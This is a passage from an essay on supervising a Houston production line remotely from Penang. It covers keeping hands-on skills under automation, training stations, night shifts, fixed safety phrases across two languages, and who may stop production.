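Matt Beane (2019) observed this problem in robotic surgery. In open surgery, a trainee learns by holding tissue and gradually doing more of the operation. A surgeon with a robot can do nearly all of it alone, so trainees mostly watched. Only a minority became competent, by practising in ways the official programme didn't provide, such as spending long hours on simulators. Those trainees were in the same room as the surgeons, whereas a trainee factory supervisor may be on the other side of the world from anyone who can do the job by hand.

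AI advice can hide gaps in experience. Good told NPR that AI has narrowed the difference between veterans like him and people with five years in the job. That helps on an ordinary night, but if an AI agent traces a fault to the wrong batch of connectors, someone has to know enough to challenge it.

Toyota has tried to preserve this knowledge by bringing back manual work. By 2014 it had set up about 100 workspaces in Japan where employees made parts by hand, partly to find ways to improve the machines. At one plant, workers who forged crankshafts by hand helped cut wasted material by about 10%. Toyota reported that result itself, and skilled workers may have found the savings without the manual work, but the example is encouraging.

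The company could keep a copy of the example line's station 9 in Penang, with real connectors, worn gripper pads and a hand tool. Supervisors would spend half a day a month there inserting connectors, first by hand and then with the robot. The practice would teach them what a crooked connector feels like, and copying one station would cost much less than duplicating the line.

Intel trains people remotely with augmented-reality headsets. The trainer wears the headset and performs a task while the trainee watches on a laptop and asks questions, and then they swap. This works well for teaching the order of the steps but can't convey how hard to push, so the training station is still useful.

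Supervisors should also spend time in Houston. A week a year takes about 2% of their time and lets them hear the line, meet the technicians and see what the cameras don't show. The company should check the immigration rules first, since a US business-visitor visa generally allows meetings and observation but not ordinary production work. If Houston has a spare console, technicians can learn the supervisors' job without travelling and find out what supervisors can't see. GE Appliances keeps experience on the floor in another way, by employing Doris Hamby three or four days a week after her 35 years full time at its Georgia plant.

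### Nights and language

Moving every supervisor to Penang doesn't reduce night work, because somebody there still has to cover Houston's day. GlobalFoundries' chief manufacturing officer said in The Star's *GlobalFoundries opens new hub facility in Penang* (2023) that the company wanted to use Penang and Bengaluru to support its factories around the clock. The two cities' time zones are only two and a half hours apart, so some people there have to work at night.

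The technicians in Houston work night shifts no matter where the supervisors are. At 3 a.m. an alert supervisor may be giving instructions to a tired technician, who is more likely to open the wrong guard or forget a tool. The supervisor should give one instruction at a time and wait for the technician to repeat it. The factory can schedule planned maintenance during the day.

Language adds to the risk. In 1990 the Colombian crew of Avianca flight 52 told American air traffic controllers that they were running out of fuel but never declared an emergency. The controllers understood the words but did not grasp how urgent the situation was. The aircraft crashed on Long Island, and 73 people died.

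English is widely used in Malaysian business, but some technicians in Houston may be more comfortable in Spanish. The two sites need a short list of fixed phrases that everyone has practised in both languages. "Clear" shouldn't be on it, because it can mean either that the jam has gone or that nobody is inside the cell. "Nobody inside, guard shut" is safer. For anything complicated, the technician can point a camera at the problem, and people at both sites can draw on the picture.

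### Who may halt production

On the example line, anyone at either site is allowed to stop a station, but people don't always use that right. A supervisor in Penang with one year of experience may hesitate to overrule a technician with 20, especially if the supervisor works for a contractor that wants its contract renewed. Technicians may also hesitate if they think people in Penang are watching how long each stop lasts.

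Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work area. The example line has only 11.6 seconds per unit, so it needs a faster procedure. A supervisor who doubts a unit's quality can send it to the holding lane and call Houston, but anyone who suspects danger should stop the station at once and explain afterwards.

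Managers can review a stop later but shouldn't cancel it. If the supervisor and the technician disagree about a restart, the station stays stopped until a more senior person at either site has looked at the evidence.

The company can test whether people feel able to use this authority by giving them practice exercises in which some faults call for stopping the whole line. A supervisor who spots such a fault but asks a manager for permission has not understood that stopping the line is part of the job. At GE Appliances' rates, a needless five-minute stop costs up to $2,500, so managers will be tempted to complain, and if they do, the next supervisor will probably wait for permission too.
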